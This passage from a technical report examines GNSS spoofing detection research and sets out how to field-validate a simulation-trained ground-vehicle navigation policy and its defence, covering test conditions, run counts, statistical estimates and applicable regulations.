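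The study does not cover drift attacks that leave the apparent manoeuvre unchanged. For example, if a vehicle is going straight and its false position creeps forward by 4 centimetres per second, it still appears to be going straight. To save computing time, the system also skips the model when speed and turning rate are steady, so the model was used on 14 per cent of clips. Aldeen and colleagues acknowledge that a slow drift could exploit this, and they suggest calling the model at regular intervals as well.

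A more basic problem in the arena is that the detector counts a vehicle as moving only if its GNSS speed exceeds 2 metres per second, which is the arena vehicle's top speed. Someone would have to choose a new threshold and measure the detector's false alarms again.

### Learning from radio recordings

TEXBAT, the Texas Spoofing Test Battery, is a collection of GPS radio recordings with and without spoofing. The recordings preserve details that an edited coordinate lacks, such as signal strength and the frequency shift caused by motion. Noman Chowdhury and colleagues trained a network to sort short samples into seven classes, one genuine and six spoofed. The network gained 1 point for a correct answer and lost 1 point for a wrong one, except on the two subtlest attacks, where it gained or lost 2.

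Each episode consists of a single decision that has no effect on the next sample, so the task is ordinary classification, although they describe it as reinforcement learning. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether a policy can cope with the consequences of its earlier actions, as a navigation policy must.

The detector identified 80 per cent of samples from a stealthy attack that an older method had missed completely. It also labelled 17 per cent of genuine samples as spoofed. At one sample per second, that rate would give a vehicle about 600 false alarms an hour.

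Even these figures may be optimistic. The researchers divided the samples at random, so the training and test sets contain moments from the same recordings. The receiver's clock time is one of the network's nine inputs, and each spoofed class corresponds to one recording, so the network could partly learn to recognise the recording instead of the attack. Testing on recordings that were entirely excluded from training would show how much this matters. The study also excluded both TEXBAT attacks on a moving receiver, which are the closest to an attack on a vehicle.

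Datasets of real radio signals can also contain simulated attacks. Mouzai, Riahla and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Multi-Channel GPS Receivers for Detecting Spoofing Attacks on UAVs*, used signals from an eight-channel receiver on a real drone, but the three kinds of spoofing in the dataset were simulated in MATLAB.

### A learned defence on a military vehicle

Madsen, Grov and colleagues (2024) at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment moved a learned defence from a simulator to a full-sized ground vehicle. *Exploring reinforcement learning for incident response in autonomous military vehicles* describes their work with a Milrem THeMIS, a tracked vehicle used in Ukraine. The agent repairs the vehicle's components when an attack disables them. It does not navigate, as the vehicle follows a given route.

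The threat model assumes that an attacker has compromised a vehicle component through the supply chain. Each attack changes the state of a randomly chosen component. In the simpler experiment, attacks switch the brake, the generator or the high-voltage system on or off, which can stop the vehicle. The agent can turn a component on, turn it off or do nothing. A second experiment adds the vehicle's heading, noise and trajectory as targets, and lets the agent publish the correct value of each.

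The experiment corrects a false heading but leaves out the hard parts of defending against spoofing. It assumes that another system has already detected the attack and that the correct heading is available to publish. A spoofed vehicle usually can't rely on either. Nobody transmitted a false satellite signal or falsified a lidar scan in the experiment.

The agents trained in a very simple simulator, where a mission needs 800 steps of driving and ends in failure after 1,800 steps. During the final tests, the chance of an attack was 10 per cent. Each result is an average over three episodes:

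| Experiment | Learning method | Average reward | Average steps used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three components | Q-learning (table of values) | −181 | 1,610 |
| Three components | Deep Q-network | −108 | 1,587 |
| Six components | Q-learning (table of values) | −410 | 1,760 |
| Six components | Deep Q-network | −262 | 1,742 |

Madsen and colleagues call both methods successful, and Q-learning outperformed random actions in a separate test, but the rewards earned still leave much room for improvement. The vehicle earns 2 points for each step in which it drives and the agent leaves it alone, plus 50 for arriving. An agent that repaired each fault in one step would finish in roughly 900 steps with well over 1,000 points.

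The team then connected the agents to the THeMIS's own simulator and, over two days, to the vehicle itself. They spent most of the first day debugging. On the second, the agents' commands reached the vehicle and changed the right components, and the vehicle switched abruptly between accelerating and braking as attacks and repairs followed each other. Its tracks responded with a delay, so it behaved differently from the simulated vehicle. The researchers did not measure how often it completed its mission or compare the two learning methods on it.

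The trial therefore shows that a simulation-trained agent can operate a real vehicle's components. It provides no success rate with or without an attack, so it cannot be used to calculate a defence's benefit. None of the experiments described here exposed a learned navigation policy on a physical ground vehicle to a live spoofing signal.

### After the alarm

A vehicle can detect most spoofing attacks and still often fail to reach its goal, because it must also respond to them. *Prediction-Based GNSS Spoofing Attack Detection* explicitly leaves that response to other work.

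The simplest response to an alarm is to stop. This is safe on the arena's level ground, but the run then ends in a timeout. With the 1 per cent detector described above, only 56 per cent of runs without an attacker are free of false alarms. If every alarm ended the run, a policy that normally succeeds 95 per cent of the time would succeed in about 54 per cent of these runs. An attacker who wanted only to halt the vehicle could do so by triggering the alarm.

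The vehicle can instead ignore GNSS and navigate by wheel odometry and inertial sensors. If the alarm comes halfway along the direct route, a 2 per cent odometry error adds about 1.1 metres of position error by the end, slightly more than the arrival radius. Sensor quality matters more for navigating this way than for detecting spoofing. *Consumer INS Coupled with Carrier Phase Measurements* describes the inertial sensors in typical mobile devices as too inaccurate to navigate by on their own, although they can help to detect a false signal.

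To continue after an alarm, a vehicle also needs a correct starting position. By then, spoofing may already have shifted the state estimator's position by several metres, and even perfect odometry would preserve that error. Zhang, Xu and colleagues address this by withholding GNSS readings from a drone's estimator until they pass a check. In the meantime, the drone navigates by its cameras and inertial sensors. They ran the system on a small onboard computer and tested it with injected GNSS data.

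The same delay would do little harm to the arena's vehicle, which travels at most 30 metres in 15 seconds. A 2 per cent odometry error over that distance is 60 centimetres. A forward drift of 4 centimetres per second would move the reported position by the same amount in that time, so the drift could still pass the check and enter the estimate.

Landmarks can correct errors that odometry cannot. Rahman and colleagues developed a fallback that estimates how far the car has travelled along its planned route and corrects the position whenever the car reaches a known junction or car-park entrance. They report position errors 85 per cent smaller than with GNSS alone in places with degraded reception. However, the speed came from the GNSS receiver, so the fallback still depended on the signal it was meant to replace. The researchers argue that wheel sensors have errors of a similar size. That may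 be true, but similar accuracy does not show that the GNSS speed can be trusted during an attack. The method also assumes that the car is on its planned route, so it cannot detect a wrong turn until the car fails to reach an expected landmark.

Without GNSS, the vehicle could limit its odometry error by using the arena's fixed posts and boxes as lidar landmarks, provided that it can tell similar boxes apart.

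A vehicle that rejects every measurement that disagrees with its estimate could keep rejecting the correct position after an attack ends. In the Texas test, the disagreement score rose sharply after the attack, because the estimator had adjusted to the false measurements and the true ones no longer matched its estimate.

Switching to a fallback also changes the observations a learned policy receives. The policy may have trained on GNSS positions accurate to within a metre or so, but after the alarm it receives a position whose error grows with distance travelled. Engineers can include such switches in training, or let a conventional controller take over and stop the vehicle. Either response needs its own test on the vehicle, starting from the speed and position error at the moment the alarm goes off.

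## How to validate an arena-trained policy in the field

The experiments described so far mostly studied ordinary driving, attacks and the response to an alarm separately. A field validation of the arena's policy has to measure all three on one vehicle. It also has to repeat the same tests in the simulator to show how much of the simulated result carried over.

### Eighteen test conditions

The test has three stages, and each stage has three kinds of run:

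| Stage | No attack | Ordinary noise | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Small independent errors, perfect grip | Persistent position error, wheel slip, missing lidar returns | False position passed through a simulated receiver and state estimator |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | Clean satellite signal fed to the real receiver by cable | The same signal with reflections, plus recorded wheel slip | False signal by cable |
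| Vehicle | Open, dry, level ground | Wet grass, buildings nearby | False signal fed to the vehicle's receiver, or an authorised live transmission |

The engineers run all nine combinations with and without the spoofing defence, which makes 18 conditions. Wheel slip and GNSS error are always present outdoors, so the "no attack" runs on the vehicle still include mild levels of both. The true position has to come from a reference instrument that the attack cannot affect, such as a surveying device that tracks a reflector on the vehicle.

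Each useful comparison changes one thing and keeps the rest the same:

| What changes | What stays the same | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator or vehicle | No attack, defence off | Transfer of ordinary navigation |
| Simulator or hardware-in-the-loop | Attack, defence on | Effect of the real receiver, estimator software and computer |
| Hardware-in-the-loop or vehicle | Attack, defence on | Effect of the antenna, ground and weather |
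| Random or chosen error of equal size | Vehicle, defence off | Effect of the attacker's choice of direction and timing |
| Defence off or on | Vehicle, no attack or ordinary noise | Cost of false alarms |
| Defence off or on | Vehicle, attack | Benefit of the defence |

The hardware-in-the-loop stage helps to show where performance drops. Suppose a policy under attack, with its defence on, succeeds in 90 per cent of runs in the simulator, 86 per cent with the hardware in the loop and 60 per cent on the vehicle. Most of the drop occurs in the move to the vehicle, so engineers should look at wheel slip before changing the receiver.

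A vehicle test without an attack cannot validate a defence, however many runs it includes. In such a test, a detector with a disconnected alarm would score slightly better than a working one, because it would leave the vehicle's success rate unchanged, while the working detector would occasionally stop the vehicle on a false alarm.

### The retained benefit

Let the gain $G$ be the benefit of a defence under attack, as defined at the start. Dividing the gain on the vehicle by the gain in simulation gives the *retained benefit*:

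$$B = \frac{G_{\text{vehicle}}}{G_{\text{simulation}}}$$

A hypothetical case shows how it works:

| Success under attack | Defence off | Defence on | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 40% | 90% | 50 points |
| Vehicle | 35% | 60% | 25 points |

The retained benefit is 25/50, or 50 per cent. In the wet-grass example at the start, it was 2.5 per cent, because the gain shrank from 80 points to 2.

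The retained-benefit ratio can mislead if it appears without the four success rates behind it. If the attack is weaker on the vehicle and leaves it with a success rate of 80 per cent, a perfect defence can add only 20 points, compared with 50 in simulation. The retained benefit is then 0.4, even though the defence prevents every failure. Reporting the share of failures that the defence prevents therefore helps too. In the earlier hypothetical case, that share is 50 out of 60 in simulation (83 per cent) and 25 out of 65 on the vehicle (38 per cent).

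The "retained benefit", which is the gain on the robot divided by the gain in simulation, is meaningless when the simulated change is small. Abi Hana and colleagues tested photorealistic training images, which are not a defence but illustrate the problem. On the obstacle course, a loss of 1 point in simulation and a gain of 28.5 points on the robot give a retained benefit of −28.5.

### How many runs

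With $n$ independent vehicle runs per condition, and success rates of $p_1$ with the defence and $p_0$ without it, an approximate 95 per cent interval for the gain is

$$(p_1 - p_0) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_0(1-p_0)}{n}}$$

For the rates in the hypothetical case and 50 runs per condition, the interval is 25 ± 19 points, or roughly 6 to 44. (These are assumed underlying rates, since 50 runs cannot produce exactly 35 per cent.) If the simulated gain is known almost exactly, the defence retains somewhere between 12 and 88 per cent of it. Such a trial would show that the defence helps, but not whether it keeps most of its simulated benefit or very little. Narrowing the interval to ±10 points takes about 180 runs per condition.

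Pairing the runs reduces the number needed. The team drives each layout twice with the same start, goal and attack, once with the defence on and once with it off, in random order. Difficult layouts then lower both success rates, so their effect on the difference largely cancels out. In the best case, where the defence never turns a success into a failure, 50 pairs narrow the interval for that difference to about 13 to 37 percentage points.

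Rare failures need far more runs. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that a clean record still allows, at 95 per cent confidence, is the one for which this chance equals 5 per cent:

| Runs without a failure | Failure rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

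*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual number of physical trials in robotics research at 20 to 40. Even 40 runs without a failure are consistent with a true failure rate as high as 7 per cent. To show that the rate is below the 1 per cent limit, a team needs 299 runs if none fail and 473 if one does.

A failure rate of 1% per run is an undemanding standard. The arena's direct route takes 57 seconds, so this rate means one failure every 95 minutes of driving. If failures were equally likely at any moment, about 10% of ten-minute missions would fail.

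### Why repeated runs are not independent

These calculations assume that each run is a fresh draw from the conditions the vehicle will meet, so they do not apply to repeated runs on one layout. Suppose a policy always succeeds on 80 per cent of layouts and always fails on the rest. A team that drives 300 runs on one layout chosen at random has an 80 per cent chance of a perfect record. It would then use the table to estimate a failure rate below 1 per cent, when the true rate across layouts is 20 per cent.

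Usually the dependence is only partial. If a team drives $m$ runs on each layout and the outcomes of two runs on the same layout have a correlation of $c$, then $n$ runs carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\,c}$$

independent ones. With ten runs on each of five layouts and a correlation of 0.5, 50 runs are worth about 9. An observed success rate of 60 per cent would have an interval of roughly 28 to 92 per cent, compared with 46 to 74 per cent for 50 separate layouts. Moving the boxes between runs is tedious, but it is worth more than additional laps.

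Runs can share other conditions too. With the 100-second time constant used earlier for satellite positioning, the position errors of two runs that start a minute apart have a correlation of 0.55. For runs that start five minutes apart it is only 0.05, and the crew will probably need that long to rearrange the boxes. The weather and the state of the grass last all day, so the team should spread the runs for each test setup over several days and mix their order. If all the runs with the defence on took place on a dry day and all the others on a wet day, the team could not separate the effect of the defence from the effect of the weather.

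### Adding simulated runs

Simulated runs can sharpen an estimate from a small number of vehicle runs if the simulator predicts, at least partly, *which* runs will fail. Badithela and colleagues use a method called prediction-powered inference. The team draws many scenarios at random, simulates all of them and drives a random few on the vehicle. The estimate of the vehicle's success rate is

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - f_i)$$

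$f$ is a simulated outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), and $Y_i$ is the vehicle's outcome in scenario $i$. The first average is over the $N$ scenarios run only in simulation. The second is over the $n$ scenarios run both in simulation and on the vehicle, and it corrects for the simulator's bias.

Suppose a policy is tested in 50 scenarios, each run both on the vehicle and in the simulator. It succeeds in 30 on the vehicle and in 40 in the simulator, including the same 30. The simulator therefore overestimates the success rate by 20 percentage points. If the policy then succeeds in 84 per cent of 2,000 further simulated scenarios, subtracting those 20 points gives an estimated success rate of 64 per cent on the vehicle, with an interval of about ±11 points. The 50 vehicle runs alone would give ±14 points, and reaching ±11 without the simulator would take more than 70 vehicle runs.

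The paired outcomes in this example have a correlation of 0.61. If they were uncorrelated, uncertainty in the correction would widen the interval to about ±18 points, and the team would do better to ignore the simulator. More simulation would not help, because the uncertainty comes from the 50 pairs.

Badithela and colleagues found the same pattern with a robot arm that picked up toy kitchen items, using 60 paired evaluations. The method saved over 25 per cent of the physical trials at a correlation of 0.72, over 20 per cent at 0.59, and none at −0.05. For one policy, the correlation fell from 0.59 to −0.05 when the researchers changed only the set of starting positions, removing the hard one of the four. Without that position, the simulator could no longer predict the remaining differences between objects. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) applies the same estimator to robot manipulation, but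 neither study tested vehicles.

A spoofing trial therefore needs a separate check of the correlation between simulated and physical outcomes under attack. A simulator may predict ordinary failures well, because a cluttered layout is difficult both in simulation and on the physical vehicle, but have no predictive value for runs in which wheel slip determines whether the detector flags a drift. Simulating each paired scenario many times from slightly different starting positions and averaging the outcomes, as Badithela and colleagues did, improves the comparison with little extra effort, since a single simulated run near a post can succeed or fail depending on exactly where it starts.

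### Conditions that the arena lacks

More runs under the arena's conditions only measure the arena more precisely. The vehicle trial also has to include conditions that the policy and its defence have not met:

| Missing from the arena | Condition in the field | Failure it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| New layouts | Boxes, start and goal moved for every run | The policy learned one route |
| Moving obstacles | A soft dummy crosses the path or appears from behind a box | Late braking; a policy that freezes |
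| Surfaces | Asphalt, gravel, wet grass, a 10-degree slope | Slip that hides a drift or sets off alarms |
| Weather | Rain, fog, dust | Missing or false lidar points |
| Longer missions | Ten minutes and one hour | Slow drifts; accumulated odometry error |
| Unfamiliar attacks | Slower drifts, later starts, GNSS and lidar falsified together | A defence that recognises only its training attacks |

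Road-vehicle law already contains a usable list of tests for moving obstacles. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) sets physical tests for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at up to 30 km/h. Testers take the smallest object that the system must detect and place it behind a curve, at the top and bottom of ramps, and beside the car's path. Other objects cross in front of the car, approach it from the side or come straight towards it. In several tests, the testers then remove the object. In the test with an object in the car's path, the car must drive on once the way is clear, so a policy that stops for everything and never starts again would fail.

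Testing every combination of conditions is impractical. Four surfaces, three kinds of weather, three mission lengths and five attacks make 180 combinations, or 360 if each is tested with the defence on and off. A practical alternative is to draw most runs at random from the full range of conditions, in the proportions expected in use, and to add a separate set of difficult cases chosen to expose failures. The random runs provide an estimate of the success rate, which including the difficult cases would distort.

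Random selection also makes it harder to tune a simulator to the test. In Euro NCAP's *Supporting Protocol Safe Driving Crash Avoidance Virtual Testing* (2025), a procedure for rating new cars, the manufacturer first submits simulated predictions for a grid of test cases. Euro NCAP then picks some of those cases at random and tests them physically. The arena's engineers could likewise submit predictions for all 360 combinations and let someone else choose which to drive.

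That person should also choose the attacks, with full knowledge of the defence, and include drifts so slow that they show up only on the longer missions.

### Stopping safely and setting the criteria

If a vehicle may hit a box during a trial, there must be a way to stop it that depends on neither the policy nor GNSS. A person with a remote control is too slow to stop it in the gap. If the operator takes a second to react and the system another 0.2 seconds, a vehicle moving at 2 metres per second travels 2.4 metres before it starts to brake, and it has only 1.5 metres to spare on each side. An onboard safety scanner can react sooner, and soft obstacles limit the damage if it reacts too late. On the wet slope described earlier, braking adds another 1.7 metres, so people have to stay well over 4 metres from anywhere the vehicle could reach.

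The safety system prevents collisions that would otherwise show up in the results, so the team should count a run as a failure whenever the scanner or the operator has to intervene. When the defence itself stops the vehicle, the mission has failed, but stopping may have been correct. The team should record "arrived", "stopped safely" and "unsafe" separately, so that a defence that merely halts the vehicle doesn't appear both safe and useful. The tests should also include alarms at awkward moments, such as at full speed, on the slope and inside the gap.

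A person who takes over after an alarm is part of the defence. ARC's *Enhancing Fault Tolerance and Resilience in Autonomous Ground Vehicles* describes a project with the US Army, begun in 2025, to measure how operators respond to attacks on a ground vehicle's perception. The planned evaluation uses simulation, which is enough to compare warning displays but cannot show whether a physical vehicle stops in time.

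The need for permission also limits field tests. The team needs a permit for any live transmission and the consent of the landowner and the insurer, who must know that the vehicle may leave its planned route.

Finally, the team has to write down its criteria before the first vehicle run and freeze the software. For the arena's vehicle, they might be:

- Without an attack, the defence lowers the success rate by no more than 5 points.
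- Under attack, the lower end of the interval for the gain is above 20 points.
- With the defence on, 299 attacked runs produce no unsafe outcome.

The hypothetical defence fails the second criterion because its interval starts at 6 points. Without that criterion, its developers could truthfully announce a 25-point improvement. The number of runs also needs to be set in advance, because a team that checks its results every day and stops when they look good will overstate the improvement. Under the valet-parking rules, the approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria, not the manufacturer.

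### Which rules apply in late 2026

Most current rules on simulator credibility concern road vehicles. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, includes principles for assessing the credibility of a "virtual toolchain", the simulators and models used to support a safety claim. A 2026 amendment, also in force, added the valet-parking tests.

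A broader regulation, draft UN Regulation 185 on automated driving, is close to adoption. It covers passenger vehicles, goods vehicles and some light four-wheelers (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). The United Nations (2026) notified its member states of the draft on 30 July 2026. It will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object, so it cannot be in force before the end of January 2027. Manufacturers will have to show that their test environments, including virtual ones, meet strict credibility criteria (UN News, 2026).

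The regulation relies less on fixed pass marks than on a *safety case*, a documented argument that the vehicle is safe. *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, a blog post from Foretellix, which sells testing software, quotes the relevant paragraphs. Assessors will check whether virtual, track and road tests together cover the intended conditions, including those at and beyond the edge of the operating range. The 18 conditions above would fit into a safety case, but the quoted paragraphs set no minimum number of runs under attack.

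A separate regulation, UN Regulation 155, covers cybersecurity. The text published by UNECE, the UN's Economic Commission for Europe, applies to cars, goods vehicles, trailers and light vehicles with at least one electronic control unit. The British Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating* page, updated in May 2026, lists a narrower group of light vehicles: quads with automated driving. According to the same page, the requirements correspond closely to ISO/SAE 21434, the industry standard for vehicle cybersecurity. Regulation 155 requires testers to verify that security measures work, focusing on the highest risks (*UN ECE R155 Executive Summary*). If the manufacturer's risk assessment rates spoofing as a high risk, the natural way to show that the defence works is to test it under attack.

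A small research vehicle or a farm robot that never uses public roads usually falls outside these approval schemes. ISO 3691-4 is a safety standard for driverless vehicles in warehouses, and Abi Hana and colleagues say their camera-based policy still has to meet it. For off-road machines, the EU's Machinery Regulation of 2023, written to apply from January 2027, is more relevant than the road-vehicle rules. Two voluntary standards can help organise the evidence. ISO 34502 covers scenario-based safety evaluation for automated driving, and UL 4600 covers safety cases for autonomous products. Developers of a vehicle like the arena's will still have to choose the attacks, the number of runs and the acceptable failure rate themselves.
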